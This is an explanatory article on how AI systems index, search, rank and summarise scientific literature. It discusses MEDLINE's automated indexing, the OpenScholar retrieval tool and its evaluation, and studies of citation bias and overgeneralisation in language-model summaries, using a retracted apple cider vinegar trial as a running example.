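# The role of AI in reviewing, summarising and curating scientific literature

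## How a finding reaches its readers, and where AI now comes in

The scientific literature consists of the articles, conference papers and reviews in which researchers report their findings. A finding reaches the people who use it through editors, referees, librarians, search engines and review writers, and AI systems now do some of the work of each. Most of these systems are built on a large language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. An AI literature tool is any AI system that finds, ranks or summarises research papers, whether a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or a specialised product.

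Researchers turn to such tools largely because there is too much to read. NCSES's *Discovery* (2026), a report from the US government's statistics agency for science and engineering, puts the world's output at 2,193,498 articles in 2014 and 3,525,866 in 2024, a rise of 61% to roughly 9,600 a day. Authors in China and India account for most of the growth. The total includes an unknown number of articles from paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers and sell places on the author list.

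Figures on how many researchers use AI to cope with this are less reliable. Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 10,480 researchers in 117 countries or economies, nearly half of whom said they frequently used AI for gathering information and editing. The share was about 48% among those with under three years' experience and about 34% among those with twenty years or more. General-purpose models made up 75.9% of the tools respondents mentioned, so the typical AI literature tool is an ordinary chatbot. A recent poll by the journal *Nature*, reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation, found that 25% of scientists used AI for research daily, 26% weekly, 15% monthly and 34% never. Neither survey measures searching and summarising separately, because Springer Nature's headline figure combines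 information gathering with editing and *Nature*'s question covered research use of any kind.

### From submission to publication

A small trial of apple cider vinegar went through most of the stages that a paper can. The Independent's *Study claiming weight-loss benefits of apple cider vinegar retracted* (2025) reports that the researchers divided 120 people aged 12 to 25 into groups that drank either a placebo or 5, 10 or 15 ml of vinegar each morning for three months. The results suggested that vinegar helped overweight people lose weight.

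Authors decide what to claim and where to submit their paper. Many now use a language model to polish or translate the text. Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* cites an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, which estimated that such models had processed at least 13.5% of those from 2024. At the journal, an editor reads the manuscript first and can reject it immediately. Otherwise, the editor usually sends it to one to three referees, experts in the field who report on its weaknesses and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, though the editor makes the final decision.

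An AI system can draft a complete referee's report. In a 2025 survey of roughly 1,600 scientists, about half said they had used AI to help with reviewing. Roy Perlis, who edits the journal *JAMA+AI*, told Undark that reviewers have become harder to recruit since the pandemic and that AI could widen the pool. He thinks people are still better than AI at judging whether a study is new and what it adds, which is much of what an editor wants from a referee.

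*BMJ Nutrition, Prevention & Health* published the vinegar trial in March 2024. The journal's publisher, BMJ Group, issued a press release, and newspapers around the world covered the trial. So most people who heard of the trial got someone else's account of it, and AI need not have been involved.

### Indexing, search and summary

Once a paper is published, readers have to be able to find it. In biomedicine the central index is MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database, which most people search through the free website PubMed. MEDLINE held over 32 million records in 2024 and gained more than 912,000 that year (Wilson, 2025, *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*). Each record is tagged with terms from a fixed vocabulary, the Medical Subject Headings. A paper that uses only the term "heart attack" is indexed under *myocardial infarction*, so a search on that heading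 will find it.

Trained indexers used to pick these headings. The library automated the job in stages, with eight journals in 2019, 40% of journals in 2021 and all of them by April 2022, as Askin, Ostapyk and Epp recount in *Filtering failure* (2025). The first fully automatic system matched trigger phrases against hand-written rules. MTIX, which replaced it in 2024, is a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The National Library of Medicine's *MTIX* (2024) explains that the library trained it on millions of records from 2007 to 2022. It learned how a paper's title, abstract, journal and dates relate to its headings, and it uses those patterns to calculate which headings are statistically likely for a new record. People then check roughly a third of the output, including clinical trials. The system is still in use, and the National Library of Medicine's *PubMed 2026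 Baseline Released* (2026) announced its retraining on the new year's vocabulary.

The reader then searches for papers. The reader chooses the search terms, and the makers of the search engine decide how to rank the results, which determines what most people read. With a chatbot, the reader asks a question and receives prose instead of a list. Chatbots produce that prose in one of two ways, and how far it is based on actual papers depends on which one is used.

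A language model on its own works by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In training, its developers run it over a vast body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions come closer to the words that really follow. The weights then hold a great deal of information about vinegar and weight loss, but it is mixed together rather than stored as separate papers that the model could look up. If someone asks whether vinegar helps with weight loss, the model generates an answer from the weights, one token at a time, without consulting any document. It generates references in the same way, as words that plausibly come next, so a paper it cites may not exist. Its information also stops when its developers stopped collecting text. A model whose training text ended in the summer of 2025 could have learned from news stories about the vinegar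 trial but not from the retraction notice, which came that September.

With retrieval, the system searches before it writes. It turns the question into one or more queries, runs them against an index (the open web or a database of papers), ranks the results, and copies the top-ranked passages into the model's input alongside the question. These passages are often abstracts rather than whole papers. The model then writes token by token as before, but its predictions also depend on the passages, and it can cite them, which gives the reader something to check. The weights still influence the wording, though, and a paper that the search ranks too low plays no part in the answer.

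### Systematic review and retraction

Doctors and guideline committees seldom act on one trial. They look for a systematic review, which gathers and weighs all the evidence on a question by a method fixed in advance. The reviewers decide which databases to search and which studies qualify, then screen the records the search finds to see which ones to include. Where the studies allow it, the reviewers pool the numbers in a meta-analysis. AI tools can now rank or screen the records, extract the data and draft the text.

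*Effect of Apple Cider Vinegar Intake on Body Composition in Humans*, a systematic review, screened 2,961 reports, kept ten trials with 789 participants, and concluded that daily vinegar significantly reduced body weight. It accepted trials in adults aged 18 and over, so a screener, human or machine, would have to judge whether to include a trial in people aged 12 to 25. The search ran to March 2025. By then, outside critics had pointed out errors in the vinegar trial, but the journal had not retracted it or issued any other formal notice.

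The journal retracted the apple cider vinegar study six months later, on 23 September 2025, more than a year after outside critics had pointed out errors, as Retraction Watch's *Study on apple cider vinegar for weight loss retracted* (2025) records. A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. Statisticians could not reproduce the results from the data, and they found analytical errors and irregularities in the data set. The authors called the errors honest mistakes and agreed to the retraction. Helen Macdonald, BMJ Group's publication ethics editor, told journalists to stop using the findings. NutraIngredients' *Apple cider vinegar and weight loss study retracted* (2025) used the words "wrong decision" in its headline to describe the choice to publish the study.

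A gap of eighteen months between publication and retraction is not unusual. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,330 retracted trials and found a median gap of 21.3 months. Journals had started 85% of the retractions and the trials' own authors only 9.2%. The findings had already spread by then. The researchers found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled retracted trials, and they recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without them. The statistical significance of the result changed in 16.0% of cases and the direction of the effect in 8.4%. Small meta-analyses were affected most. The odds of a reversed direction were 2.63 times as high with ten studies, the size of the vinegar review, as with twenty or more. Sixty-eight reviews with conclusions distorted by the retracted trials went on to inform 157 guideline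 documents.

When a trial is retracted, someone has to notice and redo any review that relied on it. This happened with the Cochrane review *Mediterranean-Style Diet for the Primary and Secondary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, which reports that a key trial was retracted and re-analysed over faults in its randomisation, and rates the evidence on deaths as low quality. Such corrections are rare if *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* is right that 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. The article also argues for automated checks to catch untrustworthy trials before reviewers pool them. Software can already look for impossible statistics in a paper or compare its reference list with a database of retractions, but the journal still decides whether to retract.

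### Three powers

Three powers affect how a finding reaches its readers. Editors, advised by referees, have the power to admit a paper to the record, and they can also remove it later. Indexers, search engine makers and the people who screen records for reviews have the power to select which papers a given reader sees. Press officers, journalists and review writers have the power to restate what a paper says, and they used it long before chatbots did.

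AI has advanced furthest in selection, where it was adopted early. MEDLINE's indexing was fully automatic by April 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. AI is also spreading quickly in restatement. It has changed admission least, since a person still signs off on the decision, and respondents to Springer Nature's survey reported using AI less for reviewing papers than for finding them. A chatbot with retrieval selects papers and restates them in a single reply, so readers can easily check the restatement but forget to check the selection.

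A reader can catch an error in a summary's wording by checking the paper. If the summary says that vinegar works for everyone, the reader can open the paper and find that it studied 120 people, none older than 25. It is harder to notice when an AI answer leaves out a relevant paper. The answer reads just as smoothly without it, and every citation may be accurate, so the reader would have to know of the paper already or run a second search to discover the omission.

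Of the two standard measures of a search or screening tool, precision is easier to check than sensitivity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant records that the tool finds, and precision is the share of flagged records that are relevant. Suppose a search returns 1,000 records, of which 20 belong in a review, and a tool flags 50, of which 18 belong. Its sensitivity is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and its precision is 18 out of 50, or 36%. Anyone can work out the precision by reading the 50 flagged records, but to work out the sensitivity, somebody also has to read the other 950 and find the two that the tool missed. Raising one measure also tends to lower the other. A tool that flagged all 1,000 records, for example, would have a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 2%.

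Reviewers who want only human studies often search MEDLINE with a filter that removes every record with a heading for animals and none for humans, so a human trial with the wrong headings is lost before anyone screens it. In *Still a filtering failure?*, three Canadian librarians, Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2026), checked 2,285 records that the filter had removed. The records were added to MEDLINE between May and December 2024, when MTIX was assigning the headings. Twenty-five of them, or 1.1%, were human studies. In the librarians' earlier work, the figure was 4.2% for the rule-based system and 2.2% for human indexers.

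So the current machine did better than the people it replaced, at least on this heading. These figures are shares of what the filter discarded, not of all human studies, so they do not measure the filter's sensitivity, and the 2026 figure rests on 25 records. The older system's mistakes are more instructive, because they came to light only when someone deliberately searched the discarded records. Hundreds of reviews used the filter while that system was running, many of its faulty records remain uncorrected, and nobody knows what the reviews missed.

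### Human oversight and automation bias

The usual remedy for such errors is human oversight, in which named people can check, correct or overrule what an AI system does. The library's checking of a third of its automatic indexing is one example. An author's duty to answer for a text that a chatbot helped to write is often offered as another, and Perlis told Undark that human authors are "responsible for every word and every number in the paper". That duty establishes whom to blame, but it does not by itself give anyone the time or the discarded records needed for checking.

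Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A screener who sees that the tool has marked a record "exclude" may agree after reading the title alone, and the review will still report that a human screened every record. Procedures can also favour the machine's output. Askin and colleagues quote an account of the library's practice according to which curators "are instructed to leave terms in place unless they are sure they are wrong", and generally do not add missing headings outside a narrow set. Cost may be a good reason for this rule, since over 900,000 records arrive in a year, but it means that the algorithm's choice stands in doubtful cases and that headings it missed are mostly not added.

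## AI literature search: which papers an answer rests on

Many AI literature tools run on commercial models and search services whose ranking outsiders cannot inspect. OpenScholar, which answers questions about the scientific literature, is an exception. Researchers at the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built it and released its code, index and model, so anyone can trace how a paper gets into an answer or is left out. *Nature* published the work in February 2026, and the earlier preprint, *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), sets out the steps in detail.

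### From question to cited answer

The index holds 45 million open-access papers and runs up to October 2024. The developers split each paper's text into 250-word blocks and put the paper's title in front of each block, which gave them 234 million passages. A small language model turns every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.

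The system turns the question into numbers too and fetches the 100 passages whose numbers are closest to it. The language model also derives keywords from the question and sends them to Semantic Scholar, Ai2's free search engine for papers, which returns the abstracts of the ten most cited papers for each keyword. A web search of academic sites such as PubMed adds up to ten more results, with the full text if the paper is open access and only the abstract if it is not.

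There may now be between a hundred and a thousand candidate passages. Comparing embeddings is quick but crude, because the system computed each passage's embedding before anyone asked the question. So another model, the reranker, processes the question and each passage together and gives the pair a relevance score. The developers trained it on scores that a larger language model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, had assigned to sample passages, so what counts as relevant here depends largely on that model's scores. The system then adjusts the reranker's scores for each paper's citation count and allows no more than three passages from any one paper. For questions that need several papers, it keeps the top ten passages.

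The language model uses these ten passages to draft an answer with citations. It then generates up to three comments on the draft. If a comment identifies missing content, for example that the answer covers only one type of task, the model writes a new query and the system searches again. The model revises the draft for each comment in turn. Finally, it checks whether the claims that need support have it and inserts any missing citations. This last step is a limited safeguard because the same model writes the claims and checks whether the passages support them, and it adds these citations to sentences it has already written.

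Asai and colleagues removed the steps one at a time to see what each contributed, using both a small model of 8 billion weights that they had trained for the job and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024. Removing the reranker, which chooses the passages, lowered citation accuracy the most. On computer science questions, the score fell from 47.9 to 28.2 out of 100 with the small model and from 39.5 to 22.9 with GPT-4o. The later correction steps had less effect. Removing the final citation check lowered the small model's score by only 3.9 points, and removing the self-generated comments raised it slightly.

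### The test and its judges

To test the system, the team built ScholarQABench, a set of 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. The test is less thorough than this total suggests, because 2,759 of the questions, all in biomedicine and neuroscience, have no reference answer and can only be used to check whether citations support the sentences they accompany.

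Another 100 questions, in computer science, come with lists of points that a good answer should include. A language model marked the answers against these lists, with 40% of the mark going to general qualities such as length and expertise. OpenScholar's small model scored 51.1, GPT-4o without retrieval 45.0, and PaperQA2, a rival literature tool, 45.6. The leads are 6.1 and 5.5 points, though the press release on Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026) page gives them as percentages. PaperQA2's citations were about as accurate as the small model's in computer science and more accurate in biomedicine, where it scored 56.7 against 50.8. PaperQA2's developers do not release their collection of papers, so Asai and colleagues supplied it with open-access papers that came partly from OpenScholar's own retrieval. The results therefore do not compare the two tools' own searches.

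PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote full answers to the remaining 108 questions, spending an average of 56 minutes on each. They could use ordinary search engines but no language models. Sixteen scientists then compared these answers with the machine's. Twelve of them had also written answers, but none judged an answer to their own question.

| System | Judges preferred the system | Tie | Judges preferred the expert |
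|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar, small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

The 51% in the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) is the figure for the small model. OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the experts', but length explains little of how well the judges rated them. Asai and colleagues tested this on 50 questions by cutting the GPT-4o version's answers to about 333 words. The judges still preferred the shortened answers to the experts', or rated them equal, in 75% of cases, close to the 76.8% for the full-length answers.

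A bigger problem, which Asai and colleagues concede, is that the judges may have paid more attention to the overall quality of the writing than to whether the facts and citations were right. The judges spent about five minutes on each comparison. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% mentioned the answer's coverage and only 9% mentioned the citations. Some judges did complain that OpenScholar had cited outdated papers or missed more representative ones.

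The benchmark cannot score that complaint, because it contains no list of the papers an answer ought to cite. Its citation recall measure is the share of claims that have a supporting citation, so an answer could leave out the most important trial in its field and still score 100%. The comparison is therefore good evidence that scientists found the answers useful, but weak evidence that the search found the right papers.

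The scores are also old, since the tests used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and an edition of the index that stopped at January 2023. Ai2's *Now in Nature* lists later work, including a report writer in its research assistant Asta, DR Tulu, a system that searches in several steps, and a revised set of the computer science questions. Newer tools may well choose papers better, but they still have to pick a few out of millions.

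### What gets a paper into an answer

A paper cannot appear in an answer if it is missing from every source the tool searches. OpenScholar's index contains only open-access papers, and a paywalled paper can enter only through the outside services, as an abstract. Paywalled papers are therefore at a considerable disadvantage. A 5,000-word open-access paper has twenty passages in the index, and any one of them can match a question, even one about a side effect mentioned only once. For a paywalled paper of the same length, the tool can search only the abstract, which probably omits the side effect. Asai and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in fields where access to papers is more restricted.

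The search then favours passages that are similar to the question. Someone who asks whether vinegar helps people lose weight will get passages about vinegar and weight. A trial of acetic acid, the main acid in vinegar, that measured waist circumference is also relevant, but its passages may be less similar to the question. Embeddings reduce this problem compared with a search for exact words, but don't eliminate it.

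Citation counts affect OpenScholar's choice of papers twice, once when Semantic Scholar returns its most cited papers and again in the reranking. One reason to use them is that a high count is a rough sign that other researchers found the paper worth citing. But counts take years to build up, so a trial that came out last month has none, and they do not fall when a journal retracts a paper. Also, if a tool shows a paper to thousands of readers because it is well cited, some of them will cite it, and it will rank higher the next time.

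The number of passages a model receives also limits how many papers its answer can rest on. Ten passages, with at most three from any paper, come from four to ten papers. In a check of its references, OpenScholar's small model cited an average of 9.65 papers per answer in computer science and 6.25 in biomedicine. Adding more passages does not always help. Without OpenScholar's training, Llama 3.1 8B gave better answers with ten passages than with five, but worse ones beyond ten, while the version trained for OpenScholar could handle twenty.

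### Which papers language models favour

Several researchers have measured what kinds of papers language models suggest. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and checked 69,557 of them against three databases. The models invented many of them. Of those that clearly matched a real paper, 77–92% were open access, depending on the model, compared with typically 50–55% of the literature. The median paper had between 359 and 1,133 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in these fields generally.

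Naser asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, which explains some of the popularity gap, because influential papers are almost by definition highly cited. The open-access gap is harder to explain this way, because Naser didn't ask for free papers. Naser suggests that free papers are more plentiful in the text that models learn from. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano invented the fewest references but also leaned most heavily towards open-access and highly cited work, so a model can evidently get better at citing real papers without citing more obscure ones.

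*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by putting models and human authors in the same position and comparing what they cited. The study took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language, and removed each sentence that contained a citation. Six models then filled the gaps. Each received the sentences before and after, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works to cite. For the same kind of citation, the papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. The models' choices were also older.

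The tendency was strongest where human authors contrasted their work with someone else's, such as a rival method or a contradictory finding. For these contrasts, they cited newer and less famous papers, which averaged 322 citations, compared with 670 for papers they mentioned only as background. Contrasting citations also made up a smaller share of the models' citations (11% to 17%) than of the human authors' (19%). A reader who wants to know whether a finding is disputed needs these papers, and a preference for popular work tends to exclude them.

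Two features of the design probably exaggerate the differences. All 1,746 papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so that data lacked some of the newest work the human authors cited, and the models' references were bound to look older. Liu and colleagues also had to drop references they could not match to a database, which removed 13% of the human references but between 18% and 60% of the models'. If a model is more likely to garble the title of an obscure paper than a famous one, dropping the unmatched references makes its choices look more conventional than they are.

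Studies conflict on whether models prefer older or newer papers. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models preferred highly cited papers, as in the other studies, but also preferred more recent papers, shorter titles and prestigious journals. The evidence that models prefer highly cited papers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prefer old or new ones.

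Naser and Liu and colleagues tested references that models produced from their weights, without retrieval, so their figures do not apply to a search tool like OpenScholar. Retrieval should reduce any bias towards old papers, because an index can include papers from last month. How developers build the search tool determines whether it also reduces the bias towards popular and open-access papers. OpenScholar's developers built in both biases by indexing only open-access text and adding citation counts to the ranking.

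### Forty papers and a hundred readers

A shared ranking concentrates readers on a few papers. Suppose that 40 papers are relevant to a question, that an answer can cite eight, and that 100 readers ask it. If each answer cited eight papers at random, any given paper would have an 80% chance of being left out of a particular answer, but only about a one in five billion chance (0.8^100) of being left out of all 100. Every paper would almost certainly reach at least one reader, and the average would be 20. If all the answers follow the same ranking instead, eight papers reach all 100 readers and the other 32 reach none.

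Like other omissions, this loss cannot be seen in any single answer. It becomes apparent only across a group, when nobody at a meeting or on a guideline committee happens to know of the trial with contrary results.

A little variety largely prevents this, though attention remains very uneven. Suppose six of the eight places always go to the same six papers and the answer draws the other two at random from the remaining 34. With 100 readers, each of the 34 has only a 0.2% chance of going unseen, so probably all of them would be seen. But each would have about six readers, while each of the favoured six would have 100.

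Real answers fall in between. Two people who type the same question into OpenScholar should get the same 100 passages from its index, but people word their questions differently and use different tools. Naser compared the titles that different models produced. For most pairs of models, between 15% and 25% of the combined titles appeared on both lists. For GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which come from the same family, the overlap was 54%. Invented titles rarely match, so the overlap among real papers must be higher than these figures.

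The random draw is only a benchmark, since researchers didn't choose papers at random before AI either. They have long used the same few search engines and cited people they know. Liu and colleagues mapped co-authorship and found that human authors often cited people close to them in this network, especially in support of a claim, while the models cited people further away. An AI tool could widen the selection for a researcher who mostly reads friends and former colleagues, even as it steers everyone towards the same well-known papers.

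If the ranking is good, 100 readers who get the same eight papers are all well informed, and for a settled question that may be all anyone needs. But a mistake in the ranking, such as leaving out an important paper, affects all of them at once. If their answers drew on different papers, some readers would have seen the missing one and could tell the others.

### Narrower topics in research that uses AI

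People who worry that AI search will narrow science often have in mind a much larger study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), since published in *Nature*. It examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI methods, and it flagged 310,957, or 0.75%. On a sample, its labels agreed well with those of human experts.

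To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into an embedding, much as OpenScholar does with passages, and calculated how wide a region a batch of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. The narrowing appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many researchers are working on one popular problem with little exchange among them.

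Individual scientists who used AI, by contrast, published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, which summarises the *Nature* version of the study, reports that they also received 4.85 times as many citations. Hao and colleagues think that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plentiful data because its methods work best there. They acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI use caused the differences.

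These findings don't measure what search tools do. The papers mostly use AI to analyse data, for example with a neural network that classifies images. The most common methods include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are decades older than ChatGPT. Most of the period studied also predates chatbots. The suggested cause differs too, because a shortage of data can keep scientists away from a topic however well a search engine ranks the papers on it.

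The study could not have detected even a large effect of AI search. A chemist who finds all her references with a chatbot but runs her experiments in the usual way will not mention the chatbot in her abstract, so Hao and colleagues would count her paper as non-AI. Users of search tools are therefore mixed into the comparison group. Testing whether the tools narrow what people read would require comparing the reading and reference lists of researchers who use them with those of researchers who do not, preferably after assigning the tools at random.

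## AI summaries that claim more than the study found

An AI literature tool can pick the right paper and still misstate its findings. A common fault is overgeneralisation, or stating a finding more broadly than the study supports, for example by leaving out which patients took part. This is harder to spot than an invented result because most of the summary comes from the paper.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often AI summaries claim more than the study found. They compared the conclusions in 4,900 summaries from ten language models with those in the original texts.

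### Three ways to widen a claim

Suppose a twelve-week trial tested a new drug in 240 adults aged 40 to 60 with mildly raised blood pressure. It found that 38% of those who took the drug reached a normal reading, compared with 24% of those who took a placebo. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways a summary might change a result like this.

An AI summary might leave out the numbers and the limits and read simply, "The drug normalises blood pressure." Linguists call an unquantified statement about a whole category a generic. A doctor who read only this would expect the drug to work for most patients, perhaps including a woman of 78 with severe hypertension. In the trial, 62% of those who took the drug did not reach a normal reading, and no participant was over 60.

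A summary might instead keep the numbers but change the past tense to the present: "38% of adults aged 40 to 60 with mildly raised blood pressure reach a normal reading on the drug." The original described the people in one trial, but this sentence describes such patients in general. A health minister might then budget for 38% of them to respond, although trial volunteers may take their tablets more reliably than other patients.

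A summary might also turn a description of the results into a recommendation, such as "Doctors should offer the drug to adults with mildly raised blood pressure." The trial compared the drug only with a placebo, but a policymaker would assume that somebody had weighed its side effects and price against those of existing treatments.

Two coders marked a text as generalised if its conclusions took any of these broader forms, and as restricted otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know where each text came from, coded 100 of the texts and mostly agreed with them. All three judged only whether a summary went further than the original, not whether its broader claims were true.

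### What the ten models did

Peters and Chin-Yee tested four models in wide use in January 2024 and six newer ones in March 2025. The texts to be summarised were 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full clinical articles. The researchers used three prompts: a simple request for a summary, one that asked the model to work step by step, and one that asked it to avoid inaccuracies. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% already had generalised conclusions. The table shows the share of the models' summaries that had generalised conclusions.

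| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
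| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

The paper's best-known figure is that the worst models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, but that range is how far ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek exceeded the abstracts' rate of 20%. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes the top figure as the share of cases in which models "produce inaccurate conclusions". This overstates the finding, because the coders did not check whether the conclusions were wrong, and the 73% comes from one model with one prompt.

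Asking for accuracy made most models worse, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The request nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the simple prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, but they did not test this. They also conjecture that models overgeneralise because the people who rate their answers during training may give higher marks to confident, widely applicable answers than to hedged ones.

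Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude models, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But 40% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained generalised conclusions, twice the share of the abstracts and almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41%. The paper counts ChatGPT-4.5 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the six models that overgeneralised, because ChatGPT-4.5's p-value (0.047) was below the customary 0.05 threshold and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's (0.064) was above it.

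AI summaries of the full articles were also compared with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new studies for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* describes this as "five times more likely", and the paper's own abstract uses similar words, but the figure compares odds, not probabilities. If half of the experts' summaries generalised, for example, 83% of the models' summaries would.

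All ten models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the coding on their successors. The closest study is *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), in which people rated summaries written by humans, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 without knowing which was which. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4's and Claude's scored higher for coherence. But the faithfulness ratings covered every kind of mistake, not just overclaiming, and not all the texts were scientific papers. In a much smaller test, described in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear, though Grawitch calls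 the check anecdotal.

### How readers take general statements

How much harm a generic does depends on what readers take it to mean. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) took 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", and wrote three versions of each: a generic, one in the past tense, and one with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). A group of 192 laypeople, most with a bachelor's degree, and 240 experts with higher degrees rated how widely each conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

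Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did on the five-point scale, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. So the public may read a medical researcher's generic more broadly than the researcher meant it. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. There were few of them, but the result suggests that a physicist may need the limits of a medical finding spelled out as much as a layperson does. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 points higher.

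The participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Of the people who made a choice, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and only 6% the generic. ChatGPT-5 picked the generic in 52% of its responses. Peters and colleagues think that overrating generics may be why models use them so often in summaries. DeepSeek's answers do not fit this explanation well, because it gave the highest ratings of how widely generics apply but picked the generic wording only 4% of the time. Neither model had to summarise anything in this study.

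### The press team's year with ChatGPT

SciPak, the press team of the *Science* journals, writes short summaries of new papers for journalists. In December 2023 it began a year-long test of whether ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of ChatGPT, could do the same. CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* reports the team's conclusion that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak's standards".

Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the Science press team's test of ChatGPT, described it in an interview for The Last Word on Nothing, *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases* (2025). The team used three prompts, one of them based on its own template. For each paper, the writer who had already summarised it scored ChatGPT's versions from one to five. ChatGPT did well with review articles, in which a human author had already interpreted the research. When asked to summarise two studies together,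 it covered only one.

ChatGPT also turned correlations into causes several times. One paper found a correlation between a higher body mass index in childhood and the risk of schizophrenia, but the correlation disappeared in adulthood. ChatGPT proposed the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". A policymaker who believed it might fund weight-loss programmes to prevent schizophrenia. Peters and Chin-Yee's coding has no category for this mistake. It classes both "is associated with" and "increases" as present-tense claims, although "increases" is much stronger.

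The writers knew which summaries came from ChatGPT and were comparing them with their own work. Eisenstadt chose them on the grounds that only someone who knows the paper will notice when a summary leaves out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice. Their knowledge is an advantage, but their scores may still reflect a preference for their own summaries. In its report, quoted in Nasni Consultants' *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers*, the team acknowledges that the test could not account for human biases and applies only to the team's own style. The specific errors, which come from 2023 and 2024 models, are therefore better evidence than the scores.

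### When a broad summary is reasonable

Grawitch objects that much of what Peters and Chin-Yee count as error may be appropriate in a summary, because abstracts are brief and cautiously worded, while readers want a summary to explain what a finding means. Scientists also generalise, often more boldly, when they discuss their results. On this view, the study measures how closely a summary follows the original wording, but not whether a broader claim is reasonable. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some broad claims are justified and useful, but they count any broadening as an error because a user who asks only for a summary has not asked for anything beyond the text.

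Some of their own examples support Grawitch. In one abstract, bariatric surgery "was associated with" a lower incidence of obesity-related cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary kept the population and the comparison with patients who had no surgery, but changed "was" to "is". The coders counted this as an overgeneralisation, though few doctors would treat a patient differently because of the change in tense.

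The totals also depend heavily on tense. For each of the four older models, with every prompt, the number of summaries that introduced a generalised conclusion equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense. With GPT-4 Turbo and the simple prompt, for example, both were 41 out of 200. Apparently every summary counted as generalised had changed tense, whatever else it had left out. New recommendations, probably the most dangerous change, appeared in at most 5% of these models' summaries.

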